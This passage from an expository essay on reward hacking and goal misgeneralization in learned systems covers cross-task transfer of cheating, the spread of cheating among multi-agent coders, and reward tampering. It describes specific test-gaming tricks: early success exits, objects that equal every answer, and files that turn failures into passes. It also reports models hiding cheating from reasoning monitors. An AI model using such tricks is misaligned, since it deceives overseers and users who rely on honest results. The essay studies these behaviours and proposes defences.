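The wrong-model view fully explains this, since stopping is the best plan under the faulty reward. An exact solver would have found that plan at once, and someone might have noticed the fault. A small network can miss the plan and pass every test, while a larger network trained on the same reward finds it and fails.

### A correct reward and a wrong goal

Learned systems can also go wrong when the reward is right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind report, distinguishes two sources of misalignment: specification gaming, which requires a flawed specification, and goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns an unintended goal that fits the training data but leads to bad results in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) stresses that the system remains competent while pursuing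 the wrong goal.

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In the video game CoinRun, an agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, agents often missed it and ran to the end anyway.

In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward in training, and the training process settled on one. The closest classical parallel is the factory's tie at $15 per Astro, where the solver returned one of two equally profitable plans. That tie is harmless by the model's measure, because the company carries out the plan in the conditions the model describes. But the two goals in CoinRun lead to different behavior as soon as the coin moves. A solver can't keep pursuing an old goal in this way, because it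 works from the current objective each time it runs. To make the same mistake, the factory would have to keep using last month's plan after its prices had changed.

A defender of the wrong-model view could call this a scope error, since the training levels were too much alike and the failure became rarer the more often the researchers placed the coin at random during training. But a coding agent can't be checked for such errors as completely as Drela could check his first airfoil design, by listing the lift coefficients it had ignored and calculating the drag at each one. Nobody can list every situation that the agent will meet, or every goal that fits its training equally well.

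Greater competence doesn't necessarily prevent specification gaming. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans by predicting the effects of its actions and scoring them with a learned reward model. Better predictions make the system less likely to blunder, but if the reward model is biased, they also make it better at reaching the wrong goal.

A policy's behaviour in new situations can still follow a pattern. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then gave them mazes with two objects to choose from. For each agent, they fitted one score per object. In about 90% of held-out object pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

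Most of these agents had trained on one goal and then another, and they still tended to seek features of the first afterwards. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the agent's final preferences considerably. By contrast, the simplex method's starting corner can affect only which of several tied optima the method returns. The agents were small networks in simple mazes, but the result is clear evidence that the final objective alone doesn't determine what a trained system will do.

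### Habits that carry over to new tasks

Several studies from 2026 test whether language models that learn to game one task also game others. In *Countdown-Code*, models that had learned to cheat on a simple task also cheated on standard programming benchmarks, though less often on the harder one. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* reports transfer between quite different behaviours. Training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training it on sycophancy raised its rate of code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%.

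Some of this transfer may be skill rather than habit. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes models trained on some exploits and tested on others. Qwen models got better at the new exploits only when asked to cheat, while GPT-OSS models improved either way.

The best evidence for the learned-habit view comes from *Shallow Beliefs* (2026). Jose and Stastny trained a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, using a prompt that contained hints about how to cheat. After training, the model behaved worse in unrelated evaluations only in the runs where it had learned to cheat. In one of these evaluations, it had the chance to fabricate a legal violation by a colleague at a simulated trading firm.

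They then added a line to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, for the same reward, but its scores on the unrelated tests were close to those of models that had never cheated. The wrong-model view can't easily explain this result, because a solver would return the same plan whatever note the analyst wrote beside the objective.

But attempts to reproduce the broad effect with other models and training environments have given inconsistent results, and Jose and Stastny mention one that found no measurable benefit from the extra line in the prompt. Transfer to similar tasks seems more reliable. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b in coding environments with loopholes. The model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on one kind of new programming problem, but only slightly on two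 other sets of tasks.

### Gaming that spreads between agents

Agents that share their work can also pick up specification gaming from one another without training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited bypassing tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and required agents to report a task they could not complete as specified. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass in a forbidden way.

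Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When these agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence telling teams that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. 30 of 68 single agents cheated when shown that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who weren't shown it. The table shows what happened after the first cheat.

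| Situation | Share that cheated | Comparison | Share that cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accepted cheat in the team's record | 94% | Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% | The same cheat, still accepted | 96% |
| A new problem in the same conversation, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% | After seeing an empty record | 32% |
| A new problem for a fresh agent that had only the first agent's notes | 39% | After seeing an empty record | 32% |
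| In a network of 256 agents, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% | No cheating neighbour | 2% |

Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than after. Among warned agents, 20% cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% cheated when it had been accepted.

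These agents' weights never changed, so the experiments don't show a habit stored by training. The effect on new problems also largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over, which suggests that it depended mostly on the conversation. Vaid proposes that agents treat the acceptance of a cheat as permission, and that the record shows them how to do it. The results support both explanations, since it mattered greatly whether the cheat was labeled accepted or rejected, but many agents copied even a rejected one.

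The rule against cheating stayed in every agent's instructions. This weakens one possible defense of the wrong-model view, that the record simply changed the problem the agents were solving. A solver enforces a constraint to within small tolerances, while a language model can give a written rule less weight when other text conflicts with it.

The size of the effect depends on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted one cheater in each network, and on one problem the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but on a second problem none of 3,055 agents cheated. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid added the first cheat.

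In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) took small models that had learned to cheat during training and showed ten of their programs, written for different tasks, to other models. Claude Opus 4.7 then cheated in 85% of its own submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, but GPT-5.5 in only 0.4%.

Hu and colleagues also analyse when cheating spreads along a chain of agents. Suppose each agent sees k passing programs from the previous round, and a small share x of them are cheats. The chance of seeing one cheat is about kx. If an agent then copies it with probability θ, and agents that see no cheats pass honestly with probability u, cheats make up about

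kθx/u

of the next round's passing programs. Their share grows if kθ is greater than u. With five examples and a 5% chance of copying, cheating spreads on tasks that agents solve honestly less than 25% of the time and dies out on easier ones. This fits the experiments, in which honest solutions generally diluted the cheats across the full set of tasks, but cheating persisted in several chains on hard ones.

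Something similar has happened outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a group of agents that shared exploits on a message board, though it is unclear how much the board contributed.

### Agents that can reach their own judge

A coding agent can sometimes change how its work is judged, whereas the solver could not change the rounding tolerance that the depot model exploited. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, some programs ended the test run with a success code before any test could fail. Others returned an object that counted as equal to every correct answer, or added a file that made failed tests appear as passes.

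The wrong-model view can account for these cases. If the agent's actions can affect the judge, tampering is one more feasible plan that the designers forgot to rule out. The remedy is also familiar. Hu and colleagues blocked all three tricks by writing a stricter evaluator that ran each program in a separate process and compared its answers as plain text.

Tampering that training never rewarded is harder to explain. The DeepMind report describes an experiment in which language models trained in environments that allowed minor gaming, such as sycophancy, occasionally went on to alter their own code to change their reward. Shah and colleagues attribute this to both specification gaming and goal misgeneralization, since the models learned the minor gaming from a flawed reward and then extended it to tampering. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likewise says that reward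 tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization.

### Retraining changes the system

When Dantzig added a limit on bran to his diet model, the rest of the model stayed the same and the solver started again from scratch. Retraining a learned system starts from the behavior it has already learned, and may change more than the fault someone wanted to fix.

Khursheed and colleagues tested whether training a model to follow rules would keep it from learning to break them later. They taught gpt-oss-20b rules, including one against gaming evaluations, then trained it on tasks that rewarded breaking them. The model still learned to cheat, and monitors caught a smaller share of its cheating than of the original model's. In a parallel experiment, the later training rewarded answers to harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. The rule-trained models often argued in their reasoning that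 the rules did not apply, in one case calling a shiv, a makeshift knife, "just a small weapon". Such arguments preceded 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the model without rule training.

Jose and Stastny tried a different kind of protection. Before the coding training, they trained their model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find loopholes. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. Questioning the model before it learned to cheat would have wrongly suggested that the protection would work.

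Penalizing a fault can also hide it. Vaid describes earlier work in which researchers added a monitor of the model's reasoning to the training reward. Under strong optimization, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions. The wrong-model view explains this well, because training still reinforces any cheating the monitor misses. That view doesn't explain the effect of Jose and Stastny's documents, which left the later reward unchanged. It is still unclear how often retraining makes hidden faults worse. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists as an open question whether one such result, about hidden behaviours set off by a trigger, can be replicated.

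### Which checks carry over

Most of the ways that systems earn undeserved reward in training can be explained as exploiting errors in a model, as classical optimizers did. After training, it is more useful to explain a system's behavior by the habits it learned. The checks developed for classical optimizers therefore apply better during training than afterwards.

| Classical check | Does it carry over? | Reason |
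|---|---|---|
| Read the plan and question extreme quantities | In part | People can read samples of behaviour but not a whole policy |
| Use dual values to find suspicious limits | No | Training doesn't report what each requirement costs |
| Recalculate the score with a better method | Yes | It works if the agent can't influence the second method |
| Test the plan against a stated range of errors | In part | Varied conditions help, but nobody can state the full range |
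| Correct the estimated value for selection | Yes, for noise | It doesn't remove a reward model's systematic errors |
| Measure results on new cases | In part | The result applies to the version and conditions tested |
| Repair the model and solve again | In part | It works for the environment but is unreliable for a system that has already trained |

Recalculation carries over best to learned systems. Hu and colleagues counted a program as a cheat only if it passed the ordinary tests, failed the strict ones and contained a known trick. They required all three because the strict evaluator sometimes failed programs for reasons unrelated to cheating. Having a model review the code also let fewer cheats through, but separate reviewers rejected some genuine solutions.

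Comparing a new design with ordinary ones is a less reliable check for policies than for bridges. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by measuring how far their actions differed from those of a trusted policy. Each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task. A policy may differ from the trusted one because it is bad or because it is better.

Test conditions need more care. The model in most of Vaid's experiments would have looked fairly safe when tested alone, so developers should also test agents that can see other agents' graded work. They need to repeat these tests after retraining, which may have unintentionally changed the agents' behaviour.

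Repairing a training environment is most like repairing a classical optimizer's model when it is done before training. When Jose and Stastny closed the loopholes in their coding environment, the model could not learn to cheat there, and its misalignment scores stayed lower. Closing the same loopholes after a model has learned to cheat would stop those particular tricks, but the model might still look for others.
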